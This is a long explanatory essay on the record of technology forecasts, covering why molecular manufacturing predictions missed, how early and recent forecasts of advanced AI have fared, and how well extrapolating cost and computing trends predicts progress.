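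Much of the practical worry concerns heat. Thermal motion jostles everything at the molecular scale, so a mechanism will sometimes slip backwards. The chance of a slip falls roughly as e⁻ˣ, where x is the energy driving each step divided by the typical thermal energy. If x is 20, a device taking a million steps a second slips about once every eight minutes. If x is 60, a factory with 5 × 10¹⁵ such devices slips about once every six hours. Driving the steps that hard would use only about 3.5 kilowatt-hours for each kilogram of product. These simplified figures suggest that designers could control this source of error without using too much energy.

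Extra energy does not prevent contamination. Even in an excellent vacuum, stray gas molecules settle on the machinery and slightly shift the atoms it is holding. A bond may then form in the wrong place, and the machine may stick to its own product and tear both apart. Defenders of molecular manufacturing answer that a factory could run very cold, seal off each reaction, and discard faulty parts. Crude tools could cause the same problems even in a workable design, so the slow progress since 1986 is strong evidence that the chemistry is hard but only weak evidence that it is impossible.

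### Little money went to the work

Supporters often answer that nobody seriously tried to develop molecular manufacturing. The United States launched the multi-billion-dollar National Nanotechnology Initiative in 2001, but the money went to other kinds of research that were also called nanotechnology. In a later edition of *Engines of Creation*, Drexler writes that from a distance his vision seemed to have inspired this spending, but that a closer look showed "a different reality". The 2015 federal budget provided more than $1.5 billion for the initiative, yet in the same year Open Philanthropy found no focused effort towards molecular manufacturing.

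A small share of the initiative's funding might have made a difference. Richard Jones, a physicist who is skeptical of parts of Drexler's plan, estimated that about $150 million over ten years would significantly enlarge the field. That is about $15 million a year, or 1% of what the initiative received in 2015.

However, Jones does not think money was the main obstacle. He told Open Philanthropy that progress had been slow primarily because the science is inherently difficult, while Drexler blamed a lack of agreement about whether the technology was feasible and how to reach it. Funding for some of the work may also have improved. In 2022 Ben Snodin, a Rethink Priorities researcher who had spent about nine months of working time on the subject, guessed that $10–100 million a year was going to fairly well-directed work. Most of it supported two efforts that use scanning probes, which he did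 not consider the most promising approach. If his guess is right, spending is already near or well above the level Jones had in mind, but it is concentrated on a narrow range of methods.

Protein research offers a partial test of the funding explanation. Drexler's preferred route began with designed proteins. Drug companies wanted protein research for reasons unrelated to assemblers, and governments paid for a great deal of biology, but accurate prediction of protein folding still arrived about 34 years after *Engines of Creation*. Drexler had argued that engineers could avoid the folding problem by designing proteins that fold predictably, and some had already designed short chains by 1986, so it did not block all progress. But if a well-funded early step took this long, money alone would probably not have produced assemblers by 2007 or 2015.

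The two explanations are hard to separate, because doubts about the chemistry kept funders and researchers away. Some critics gave the proposal little attention. Platt quotes Edward Wolf, an electrical engineer and former head of the National Nanofabrication Facility at Cornell, as saying that he could not comment on Drexler's arguments because he had not considered the work "important enough to read". The Foresight Institute says that scientists did not want the public to expect medical miracle machines from them, or to blame them for dangers they considered impossible.

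Lack of funding partly excuses Drexler's answer to Gore, since Gore's question assumed support on the scale of biotechnology's. It is less of an excuse for a year listed in a magazine table without conditions, because anyone who gives an unconditional date is also forecasting whether somebody will pay for the work.

### Profits along the way led elsewhere

According to Reason, Drexler argued that work on assemblers would attract funding because several routes led to them and every step along each route would bring its own rewards. Companies and laboratories would therefore keep going without having to believe in the final goal, until it was close enough to be irresistible.

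The argument was partly right. Genetic engineers were already selling human insulin made by bacteria in 1986, and the market for engineered proteins has grown enormously since. But a company that earns money from a better enzyme has reason to make more enzymes and little reason to work on a rigid molecular arm that operates in a vacuum, so this commercial success did not lead towards a molecular factory. The scanning-probe route leads more directly to mechanical assembly, but Snodin saw few commercial uses for its first steps.

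Competition from older technology probably also held back molecular manufacturing. In 1993 Drexler expected the first high-payoff products to be molecular sensors, perhaps in home medical tests, and molecular devices that outperformed silicon, perhaps as terabyte memory chips. Fingernail-sized cards now hold a terabyte, but they use silicon chips. The chip industry kept improving a process that already paid for itself, and so took over a market that might have supported early molecular devices.

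The firm that built the first assembler also might not profit much from it. Early assemblers would mainly be useful for making better assemblers, and a competitor could benefit from that work, much as Microsoft and Apple built on operating-system research that others had paid for. An investor would have to wait ten or twenty years for this uncertain return.

This explanation accounts well for the lack of private investment, but not for the lack of government funding, since governments pay for research without expecting a product. It also depends on the chemistry, because if positioning molecules mechanically had turned out to be easy, somebody would probably have found something to sell.

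### Some of the dates were never predictions

Drexler told Gore that he did not know how to calculate the speed of a research programme. His technical work covers whether a proposed structure would be stable and how fast it would move, which can be calculated from physics without knowing when anyone will build it. Platt reports that skeptical chemists had to admit that the simulated bearings and gears would work if someone could push the particles into place. The timing depended on how to do that, which the simulations did not address.

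On this view, Drexler eventually gave a number because people kept demanding one. "Would not be surprising" is compatible with a probability of 20 or 30%, and someone who meant that should expect the event not to happen by that date. The two planning figures from 1994 are advice to people with different worries. Foresight Institute confirms that its circle was generally reluctant to make predictions in its first decade.

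This defence works for 1992 but not for the whole record. In 1994 Drexler considered twenty years a conservative planning assumption for people hoping for the benefits, which suggests he thought arrival by 2014 was likely. In 1995 he gave Wired a year without qualification. Kurzweil called 2025 the most likely year, and Merkle and Smalley, unlike Drexler, had no record of refusing to answer. Several people who understood the field well, including its future chief critic, thought the machine was roughly five to thirty years away.

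The forecasts therefore seem to have missed mainly because the chemistry was difficult, though neglect and weak incentives added to the delay. The forecasters had argued carefully that the finished machine would work, but they had only a rough impression of how many problems remained before anyone could build it. Detailed designs may have made them too confident in that impression.

### Current estimates

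Recent estimates are mostly longer. Contrary Research estimated that general manufacturing at the atomic scale was at least decades away. The economist Robin Hanson guessed in 2013 that something equivalent would take roughly 100 to 300 years. Open Philanthropy interviewed Drexler, Phoenix and three other specialists, and the other three also expected a longer wait than Drexler and Phoenix did, though they gave no dates.

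Snodin gave the most explicit figures, estimating when "advanced nanotechnology", a somewhat wider category than molecular manufacturing, would arrive. To qualify, a system must make a wide range of high-performance products for about $1,000 a kilogram or less, and each kilogram of machinery must produce a kilogram of goods in three days or less. This is a far lower standard than the one in *Nanosystems*, where the same output takes under three hours.

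He gave a 20–70% chance that such a technology is possible. If it is possible, his median date is about 2110. If the chance that it is possible is 50%, the chance that it exists by 2110 is about 25%, and the chance that it exists by any later year cannot exceed 50%. He also guessed that the field had come perhaps 10% of the way in 35 years. At that pace the remaining 90% would take another 315 years, so getting there by 2110 would require progress three to four times as fast.

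For the nearer future, Snodin gave a 4–5% chance of arrival by 2040. 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that uses this estimate in its own assessment of the risks, repeats his warning that it is unstable. He reached it by adding two routes. The chance that the technology arrives by 2040 without transformative AI coming first was 1–2%. For the route on which such AI does come first, he multiplied three guesses:

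0.16 (transformative AI by 2040) × 0.5 (the technology is possible) × 0.4 (it then arrives by 2040) ≈ 0.03

Most of his probability for 2040 therefore came from AI, although in 2022 he thought transformative AI was unlikely by then. Someone who now gives transformative AI a 50% chance by 2040 and accepts his other two guesses would put the probability of this route at 10%.

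## Forecasts of advanced AI from the 1950s to 2026

Snodin's estimate depends on when advanced AI arrives, and researchers have published forecasts of this since the 1950s. Some of the early forecasts are famously wrong, but they came from a handful of people, and most early AI papers gave no timetable.

### Simon, Minsky and Good

Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, who wrote some of the first AI programs, made the best-known early predictions. Simon presented them at a banquet for operations researchers in Pittsburgh in November 1957, and they appeared in *Heuristic Problem Solving* (Simon and Newell, 1958). He said that within ten years a digital computer would be the world's chess champion, "unless the rules bar it from competition". He also predicted that by then a computer would prove an important new mathematical theorem and write music that critics considered to have real aesthetic value,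 and that most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs or statements about the characteristics of such programs.

Simon had some evidence for this. The extracts in Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) mention a program that discovered proofs, another that learned to tell the letter O from the letter A, and a computer in Illinois that composed music. He also warned his audience that successful programs of this kind were "still very few".

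The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus checked the predictions in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965), two years before they fell due. He reports that the chess program Simon and Newell had helped to write lost to a ten-year-old novice in 1960. He also reports that a geometry program's proof of one of Euclid's most elementary theorems had already been published by Pappus in about 300 AD. One authority had praised the program and said that the greatest mathematicians had missed the proof for 2,000 years.

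In 1997, IBM's Deep Blue defeated Garry Kasparov, becoming the first computer to beat a reigning world chess champion in a match. This was 30 years later than Simon had predicted, and the wait was four times as long as he had expected. A reasonable candidate for the theorem is the Robbins conjecture, an open problem in algebra that a program proved in 1996. The other two predictions are too vague to date. When a computer scientist later asked Simon for the source of the chess prediction, he replied that all four had been "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and that in the same position he would make them again (Rapaport and Simon, 1998). For chess, that is defensible only if one ignores the date he gave and counts the prediction as a claim that a computer could do it.

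None of the four was a prediction of advanced AI. Simon did say that machines would handle the same range of problems as the human mind, but only "in a visible future". He came closer to a dated prediction in 1960, when he wrote that machines would be capable "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". Muehlhauser (2016), who read many early predictions in their original context, is unsure that Simon meant human-level AI, because the same passage expects people to keep a comparative advantage in jobs such as operating earth-moving equipment. But people can have a comparative advantage in a job that machines do better, as long as the machines' lead is smaller there than in other jobs. The context therefore changes what Simon was forecasting about employment, but not his claim about what machines would be able to do, which had not come true by 1980.

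Marvin Minsky, another founder of the field, wrote in 1961 that machines might surpass people in general intelligence "within our lifetime". He was 33 then and died in 2016. In 1967 he was "convinced" that within a generation few parts of the intellect would remain beyond machines, and that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved". If a generation is 25 to 30 years, his forecast was for the 1990s.

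Minsky may not have made the most notorious prediction attributed to him. In a Life magazine article, Darrach (1970) quoted him as expecting a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being "in from three to eight years". Minsky denied saying this and wrote a long rebuttal. Muehlhauser found good reasons to distrust the article, which calls Alan Turing "Ronald" and says a Stanford robot could explore the Moon alone when it could barely navigate straight corridors. Minsky later recalled agreeing at the time with a colleague, John McCarthy, that an intelligent system might take from four to four hundred years. The earliest record Muehlhauser found of Minsky endorsing this range is from 1981, so it is weak evidence of his view in 1970.

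The mathematician I. J. Good stated his uncertainty more clearly than either of them. In 1959 he guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years, "multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", or until about 1972 to 1989. His guess was conditional on somebody building one within a century, which he thought likely. In 1962 he named 1978 as the year machines would take over scientific research, and in 1970 he expected an "ultraintelligent machine" around 1994, give or take ten years. His central date moved 16 years later between 1962 and 1970, and even the last of these ranges ended in 2004.

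Dreyfus was right to be skeptical of these timetables, but he overreached too. He argued that some kinds of intelligent activity would have to wait for "computers of an entirely different sort", but today's AI systems run on digital computers. Muehlhauser thinks Dreyfus meant computers programmed with the methods of the 1960s, and that his criticism of those methods was largely correct for roughly the right reasons. Dreyfus had also written that no chess program could play even amateur chess, and in 1967 he lost a game to a chess program.

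At the time, it would have been hard to know whether to believe Dreyfus or the organisers of the 1956 Dartmouth conference, which launched AI as a field. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) concludes that the organisers' forecasts should, by every reasonable measure, have been much more reliable than an outsider's, but that Dreyfus's turned out to be more reliable.

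### A survey from 1972

Donald Michie, who worked on machine intelligence at Edinburgh, reported the earliest known survey on human-level AI in *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence* (Michie, 1973). Sixty-seven British and American computer scientists in or near the field estimated when computers would have the intelligence of an adult human. According to Muehlhauser, 27% chose 20 years or less, 32% chose between 20 and 50 years, and 42% chose more than 50 years.

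AI Impacts' *Michie Survey*, a summary by a group that studies AI forecasts, reports that almost all the respondents expected human-level systems to take more than twenty years, which conflicts with the 27%. The respondents chose from only five answers, and a follow-up, AI Impacts' *Michie and overoptimism*, gives their median answer as 50 years. Most of the 27% may have picked "20 years", which could mean either "within 20 years" or "in about 20 years".

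Few people would say that computers had the general intelligence of an adult by 2022, fifty years after the survey, so well over half of the respondents were too optimistic. The other 42% gave no upper limit, so their forecasts can't be scored. The respondents were much less wrong than Simon or Good, and the median wait they predicted was longer than in almost every survey since.

The survey can't show whether the famous optimists represented their field in the 1950s, because its respondents had seen fifteen years of slow progress since Simon's address. Muehlhauser's reading of several histories of AI suggests that most researchers had recognised the difficulty by the early to mid-1970s. He also points out that skeptics in the early years had less reason than optimists to publish their expectations. Researchers may have become less optimistic over time, early skeptics may have been underrepresented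 in print, or both could be true, since nobody surveyed researchers in 1957.

Later enthusiasm for AI did not always come with early dates for human-level machines. In the 1980s companies bought "expert systems", programs that applied specialists' rules to narrow tasks such as configuring computer orders. The industry grew from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions in 1988. Yet the main collection of AI forecasts contains only three individual predictions of human-level AI published between 1971 and 1992, all extrapolated from computing power. At a panel in 1984, senior researchers warned about the boom and introduced the term "AI winter" for the collapse that might follow if expectations were too high.

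### Ninety-five dates and a spreadsheet error

Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter gathered 257 predictions about AI for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group that works on the risks of advanced AI. *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) analysed the 95 that gave a date for AI with mental abilities comparable to a human's.

The forecasters had stated their predictions in many ways, so Armstrong reduced each one to a single year, which he called a median estimate. If a forecaster named a year with a 50% chance, Armstrong used that year. He took the midpoint of a range and the middle answer from a group of experts. When a forecaster gave a date only for partial AI or for superintelligent AI, he used that date without adjusting it.

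Some of these conversions take a good deal of judgement. "Within thirty years" gives a date thirty years away if it is read as a deadline, but fifteen years away if it is read as a range and the midpoint is used. A "median" in this study is often just the only date a forecaster mentioned. Armstrong published his rules in *AI timeline prediction data* and encouraged other people to produce their own estimates. The list of predictions included his own from 2007, of AI in 2207, which he no longer stood by.

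Armstrong and Sotala reported that the predicted dates were widely scattered and that gaps of fifty years between experts' predictions were common. About a third of the dates fell 16 to 25 years after the prediction: 21 of the 62 they counted as expert and 13 of the 33 they counted as non-expert. One popular explanation is that a date about twenty years away is near enough to make the work seem important but too distant to embarrass the forecaster during their career. A preference for round numbers may also contribute, since twenty is near the middle of that range.

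Armstrong and Sotala also tested a rumour that people predict AI will arrive around when they expect to die, just in time to save them. Only 12 of 55 predictions (22%) fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death, and they rejected the idea.

Their most quoted conclusion was that experts' predictions were indistinguishable from those of non-experts and from 15 earlier predictions that had failed. The comparison between experts and non-experts was a mistake, and the comparison with failed predictions was always weak because that group could include only forecasts whose dates had passed by 2012.

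Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the published spreadsheet had no column for whether a forecaster was an expert. One of the eight columns recording how each person had arrived at a prediction was called "expert authority", and it apparently covered both experts who relied on intuition and non-experts who relied on experts. 62 predictions had this label and 33 did not, the same numbers as in the study's expert and non-expert groups. Sotala agreed that the study had probably used the label to separate the two groups.

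As a result, some people were counted on both sides of the comparison. Kurzweil, Moravec, Good, Brooks and the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber each appeared at least once with the label and at least once without. Darrach, the Life journalist, had the label, while Marcus Hutter, who works on the theory of general AI, did not. The mistake had lasted four years, and Armstrong and colleagues had repeated the claim in their 2014 paper.

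Armstrong then divided the forecasters by what they did. "AGI researchers" here are people who work specifically on general AI.

| Group | Predicted AI 10–25 years ahead | Predicted AI more than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| Everyone | 36% | 22% |

The groups' forecasts no longer look alike. AGI researchers and futurists gave early dates, and people outside these fields gave late ones, although Armstrong called the data "incredibly sparse". He still saw a tendency in every group except the outsiders to predict that advanced AI was 10 to 25 years away.

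Grace's organisation, AI Impacts, also cleaned up the collection. Its *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* lists what was removed: survey results, duplicates, repeat predictions made by the same person within ten years, and entries that were not about general AI. After AI Impacts added some missing entries, the collection had 65 predictions. On Armstrong's measure, the median date stayed at 2030 and the average moved from 2040 to 2046.

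The cleaned data support some of the earlier findings. Predicted dates still vary enormously, and a forecaster's age has almost no correlation with the predicted wait (−0.017), so the data still don't support the rumour about forecasters' lifespans. Predictions made before and after 2000 put AI a similar number of years away. But the earliest forecasters do seem to have been unusually optimistic. All six predictions from before 1980 gave waits shorter than the overall median of 30 years, which would happen by chance only about 1.6% of the time (0.5⁶).

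AI Impacts also found that, in predictions made since 2000, the median date was 2033 for 13 AGI researchers and 2051 for 16 other AI researchers. People who expect general AI soon may be more likely to make it their career, so the earlier dates do not necessarily reflect better information. No one can yet tell which group is more accurate, because most of the dates have not arrived.

AI Impacts also compared the public predictions in the collection with private surveys of similar people. The survey medians were about a decade later, though the gap ranged from two years earlier to 23 years later. This would be expected if people with surprising views are keener to publish them. Muehlhauser found another source of bias. About 70% of the cleaned collection came from the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit group of 1990s futurists, and people whom one blogger interviewed in 2011 and 2012. A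 search by people in a different social circle might have produced quite different dates.

### Milestones that have come due

Forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive are hard to score, but forecasters have also given dates for narrower achievements. In 2016, 352 researchers who had presented work at two leading machine-learning conferences estimated when AI would be able to do various tasks. The table shows the year by which AI would have a 50% chance of being able to do each task, according to their combined forecasts.

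| Task | Survey's date | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | 2020 | Roughly on time; a program beat elite professionals at six-player poker in 2019 |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop worker | 2022 | Late; no robot could do it by then |
| Write simple algorithms in the programming language Python | 2024 | About three years early |
| Write a high-school history essay that earns a high grade | 2026 | About three years early |
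| Match the best entrants in the Putnam mathematics competition | 2050 | About 25 years early |

The Putnam is an annual mathematics contest for North American undergraduates. In November 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that one of its models had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 exam. The best student scored 90. The model had far more computing time than a student has, and the company reported its own result, but the forecast was off by 25 years, so it would probably still be wrong even if the grading was quite generous.

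These five tasks were selected from a longer list, so they don't give a hit rate. They do suggest that the 2016 researchers underestimated progress in writing, programming and mathematics, and overestimated it in handling physical objects. Albright and others found a similar pattern in older forecasts, where predictions about information technology turned out better than the rest.

Forecasts of adoption can err in the opposite direction from forecasts of ability. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks later won him a Nobel Prize, said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would read scans better than radiologists within five years, or perhaps ten. AI systems have since matched specialists on some kinds of scan, but hospitals still employ radiologists and train new ones. Reading images is only part of the job, and hospitals also have to consider regulation,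 liability and cost.

Adoption has been much quicker in programming. Kokotajlo (2026) notes in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, had annualized revenue of more than $2.5 billion nine months after its release. Programmers can try such a tool in an afternoon and discard what doesn't work. Someone who judged the market for programming tools by how the radiology forecast turned out would have been far too pessimistic.

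### Experts and superforecasters

The clearest test of probability forecasts about AI comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022. The Forecasting Research Institute recruited 80 experts and 89 superforecasters, people with excellent records on mostly short-range questions. The participants made forecasts, argued about them in teams and revised them. Among other things, they predicted how well AI systems would score on standard tests by mid-2025 and when AI would perform at gold-medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for secondary-school students.

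In July 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind both announced systems that had reached the gold-medal standard by solving five of the six problems. The table gives the average probability that each group had assigned to what happened.

| Outcome by mid-2025 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) | 25.0% | 7.2% |
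| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal level at the Olympiad | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Both groups underestimated AI on all four questions, and the superforecasters did so by more. The median expert expected the Olympiad result in 2030 and the median superforecaster expected it in 2035, but it came in 2025, five and ten years earlier than they forecast. These errors are more striking because the forecasts were scored only three years after they were made.

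Four misses in the same direction are weaker evidence than they seem, because rapid progress in language models affected all four questions. They are also little evidence about superforecasters' skill in general, but they do show that people with a good record on elections and economic statistics still made a large error about AI. On the Olympiad question alone, the experts gave the actual outcome a probability of 8.6%, almost four times the superforecasters' 2.3%.

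A later panel made a similar mistake about biology. The institute asked 46 biosecurity and biology experts and 22 superforecasters when AI would match a team of top virologists at solving practical laboratory problems. Most of them did not expect this before 2030. When researchers ran such a test in 2025, OpenAI's o3 model had already reached that level. The capability existed, or very nearly did, when the panel made its forecasts, which suggests that some experts' forecasts were too late partly because they didn't know what current systems could do.

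These tests all had fixed questions and clear answers. A system can win a mathematics medal and still lack other abilities that the definition requires, so forecasts of advanced AI may not be too late by the same amount.

### How much the definition changes the date

The researchers surveyed in 2016 also gave dates for human-level AI, which depended heavily on the question's wording. Their combined answer gave a 50% chance that unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers within 45 years. When the question was about every occupation instead, they gave a 50% chance within 122 years. Since occupations are made up of tasks, machines that could do every task should be able to do every occupation. The researchers apparently thought about whole jobs differently, so quoting only one figure can make them look either optimistic or skeptical about how soon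 human-level AI will arrive.

Definitions matter even more to people who expect AI soon. An essay on the blog Planned Obsolescence claims that for someone whose median is only a few years away, a change of definition can easily double or triple the wait. It illustrates this with three stages in the automation of AI research:

- Adequacy: AI systems could make at least some progress with no human researchers.
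- Parity: losing the AI systems would slow research more than losing all the people.
- Supremacy: research would go faster without the people.

The essay forecasts adequacy within the next couple of years, parity perhaps two years after that, and supremacy within another year. Someone who accepts this forecast could truthfully say that AI will automate AI research in two years or in five, depending on which stage they mean. All three stages exclude chip factories and power plants, so none amounts to self-sufficient AI.

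Metaculus tries to avoid vagueness by attaching concrete tests to its questions. Its question about the "first general AI system" requires a single system to hold a long conversation in which expert judges can't tell it from a person, answer exam questions, write programs and assemble a complicated model car from its instructions. Robotics could therefore delay the date even after a system had passed all the other tests. Metaculus's question about "weakly general AI" has no physical task, and forecasters give it earlier dates.

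### Medians that move

AI researchers' forecasts have not moved steadily in one direction across surveys. The same organisers ran the 2016 survey again in 2022 and in 2023, when 2,778 researchers took part.

| Survey | 50% date for every task | 50% date for every occupation |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |

Between 2016 and 2022, the forecast date for tasks hardly changed, while the date for occupations moved 26 years later. Then, in a single year, both dates moved much earlier, the one for occupations by 48 years. OpenAI released ChatGPT between the last two surveys, and researchers may have been responding to it and the models that followed. Nothing that year could have shown directly that full automation was 48 years nearer. The change suggests that few researchers had a firm view about events a century away.

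Metaculus forecasters changed their minds even more. In 2020 their date for the first general AI system was roughly fifty years away, and by early 2025 it was five or six years away. Later in 2025 they pushed the date back by a year or two. Forecasters who are learning should revise their dates in both directions, but a change from fifty years to six is too large to be a refinement of the first estimate. Anyone who relied on the 2020 forecast would now have to consider either that forecast or the 2025 one badly wrong.

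The forecasts behind *AI 2027* have also moved both earlier and later. Kokotajlo and four co-authors published the scenario in April 2025. It describes AI systems taking over programming at a leading company in early 2027, then research, with advanced AI following within months. The authors lengthened their forecasts after publishing it. They also graded its predictions for 2025 and estimated that events were moving at roughly 65% of the scenario's pace.

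The consequence for the next milestone is easy to work out. The scenario allows about 23 months between its publication and the automation of programming in March 2027. At 65% of that pace the same progress takes

23 ÷ 0.65 ≈ 35 months

which ends in about March 2028. Kokotajlo likewise concludes that this milestone would come in 2028 if the pace holds. The authors graded their own work, and one year of results can't test the scenario's most important claim, that automated research will then make progress much faster. A forecast can be close to right about 2025 and badly wrong about what follows.

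In April 2026, three months after publishing their previous forecasts, Kokotajlo and his co-author Eli Lifland moved their dates earlier again. Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" went from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's went from early 2032 to mid-2030. They define this milestone as the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Their medians for AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks also moved about a year and a half earlier.

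The main reason they give is that AI programming had improved faster than they expected, as measured by METR's record of the length of tasks AI systems can complete. But Kokotajlo also lowered his requirement for an automated coder. He had assumed it must succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take a person three years, and he reduced this to one year because Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released in February, impressed him. Part of the change in his date therefore comes from the lower requirement, which measurements of past progress cannot confirm.

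## Forecasts made by extending measured trends

Kokotajlo's date for an automated coder depends on his judgements of how fast the length of the tasks that AI can complete will grow and how long a task an automated coder must be able to handle. Every forecast based on a measured trend requires the forecaster to extend the trend in something like cost, computing power or task length, and to decide what level of it would bring the capability people care about.

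Researchers have tested how well extending trends works for dozens of technologies, and the forecasts are accurate enough to be useful. Nobody has tested in the same way how well those trends predict when a capability will arrive, and the best-known early attempt to do this for advanced AI gave a date that proved too early.

### How well trends continue

Moore's law is the most famous trend in technology. Gordon Moore of Intel predicted that the number of transistors on a chip would double every two years. A more general form of the law holds that a technology's cost falls by about the same percentage every year. Wright's law, which Theodore Wright proposed in 1936 from his work on aeroplanes, holds that cost falls by the same percentage each time the total number of units ever made doubles.

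Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, compared these two laws with four other formulas on 62 technologies, including transistors, solar panels, aluminium and beer. They tested the formulas by hindcasting. For each technology, they fitted each formula to the data available at a past date and compared its forecasts with the costs that followed. Wright's law produced the best forecasts, with Moore's law close behind. A formula that combined the two laws fitted past data well but forecast so poorly that they dropped it from the comparison.

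The two laws perform similarly because production tends to grow by a steady percentage each year, so time and experience increase together. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), a later set of hindcasts, found that when one law's forecast is too high or too low, the other's usually is too, by a similar amount. Getting the same answer from both therefore tells a forecaster little more than using one.

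The errors grow as forecasts reach further ahead. Using data up to 2009, Nagy and colleagues forecast that electricity from household solar panels would cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with an expected error range of 3 to 12 cents. For 2030 they forecast 2 cents, with a range of 0.4 to 11 cents, so the expected error grew from a factor of two to a factor of about five.

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out how large such errors should be. They treat a technology's cost as a trend with random yearly shocks. Each year the logarithm of the cost changes by a fixed amount plus a shock, and the shocks never wear off, so one bad year leaves every later cost higher than it would have been. If a forecaster estimates the trend from the last m yearly changes and extends it τ years ahead, the variance of the error is roughly

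σ²(τ + τ²/m)

where σ is the standard deviation of the yearly shocks. The τ term comes from new shocks, which build up after the forecast. The τ²/m term comes from the forecaster's imperfect estimate of the slope. A small mistake in the slope does more damage with every year of extension, and a longer past record makes the mistake smaller.

Suppose the yearly shocks are about 10% (σ = 0.1) and the forecaster has 15 past changes to work with.

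| Years ahead | Variance | Standard error (natural logarithm) | Error as a factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.01 × (5 + 25/15) = 0.067 | 0.26 | 1.3 |
| 20 | 0.01 × (20 + 400/15) = 0.467 | 0.68 | 2.0 |

The actual cost should fall within one standard error of the forecast about two-thirds of the time. One standard error is a factor of 1.3 either way five years ahead and a factor of 2 either way twenty years ahead. At twenty years, the range that covers 95% of outcomes runs from about a quarter of the forecast to four times it.

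Farmer and Lafond made 6,391 hindcasts for 53 technologies, up to 20 years ahead, and the squared errors were about twice as large as this formula implies. Shocks tend to persist, so an unusually good year often precedes another. With the persistence that best fits their data, the standard errors in the example rise to about 0.34 and 0.92, which correspond to factors of 1.4 and 2.5.

For a technology whose cost falls by about 10% a year, an error of 0.92 equals about nine years of progress. Mullins's 30% rule allows an error of six years on a 20-year forecast, so roughly half of such forecasts would pass, close to the 49% that Mullins found for numerical trends. The match is partly luck, since those forecasts covered different quantities and horizons, but it suggests that this method may not be able to do much better than 50% under that rule. Forecast dates for faster-improving technologies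 aren't much more exact, because their yearly shocks tend to be larger too.

The hindcasts probably make the method look slightly more accurate than it is. Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and dropped 13 whose costs had not clearly fallen over the whole record, including nuclear electricity, which had become more expensive. A forecaster at the start of the record could not have known which trends would stall. Farmer and Lafond report that their basic results hold when they vary the data included. At horizons beyond 11 years, progress was somewhat slower than the trends implied, though few technologies had records long enough to test this.

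A more basic limit is that both studies covered only technologies that already existed and had a price, so nobody could have run the same test on assemblers in 1986. A trend can also level off without any sign of this in its past. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), from the group behind *AI 2027*, gives a deliberately simple example. The leading AI companies had revenue of about $20 billion, growing about 4.1-fold a year. At that rate, their revenue would reach $100 trillion, close to the output of the world economy, around the end of 2031. The group gives this calculation some weight but points out that every earlier fast-growing technology sector eventually levelled off.

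### Experts against trend lines on energy costs

Meng, Way and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, compared experts' past forecasts of the 2019 costs of six energy technologies with those that trend models based on Wright's and Moore's laws would have produced at various past dates. The trend models' central forecasts were closer to the actual costs, and their ranges included those costs more often.

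The experts underestimated how far costs would fall, and so did the models for almost every technology. Meng and colleagues think this was probably because policy, social change and market forces transformed the energy sector. If so, extending the old trend could not have captured the change, although it still did better than asking experts. Six related technologies over one period can't show that technology forecasts are generally too pessimistic. CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, a summary from a climate research centre, quotes the same caution from the research team.

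Experts also have a social reason to avoid forecasting steep falls in cost. Ajay Gambhir, who studies energy systems, told Quartz that experts "risk getting laughed out of the room" if they forecast an 80% fall in ten years, even though the cost of solar power had already fallen that fast. But experts can also be too optimistic. According to Farmer and Lafond, forecasts of the cost of American nuclear power were too low by about a factor of three for several decades. The more consistent fault is overconfidence. *A strategy to improve expert technology forecasts* (Savage, Davis and colleagues, 2021) summarizes earlier reviews in which actual values fell outside experts' ranges too often. In Meng and colleagues' forecasts for 2030, the experts again gave narrower ranges than the models.

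### From computing power to human-level AI

Forecasters can predict cheap solar power almost directly by extending the trend in its price, because price is the quantity people care about. To forecast advanced AI from the trend in computing power, they must also estimate how much computing power such AI needs. Moravec based his estimate on the human brain. He estimated how many operations a second the brain performs, then extended the trend in computer speed to find when machines would match it. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, he arrived at 2010 in 1988 and revised the date to 2040 in 1999. Around 2000, Kurzweil and Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, used the same approach and arrived at the late 2020s.

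Moravec's 1988 forecast wrongly inferred human-level AI from computing speed. He estimated that the brain performs about ten trillion operations a second, and the fastest supercomputers passed that speed in the early 2000s, well before his forecast date of 2010. Human-level AI did not follow, because it also requires a program that makes the machine think like a brain, which nobody had in 2010.

If computer speed doubles every 18 months, a tenfold error in the estimate of the brain's computing power equals 3.3 doublings and shifts the forecast date by only five years. A better estimate could therefore hardly explain why Moravec moved his date by thirty years.

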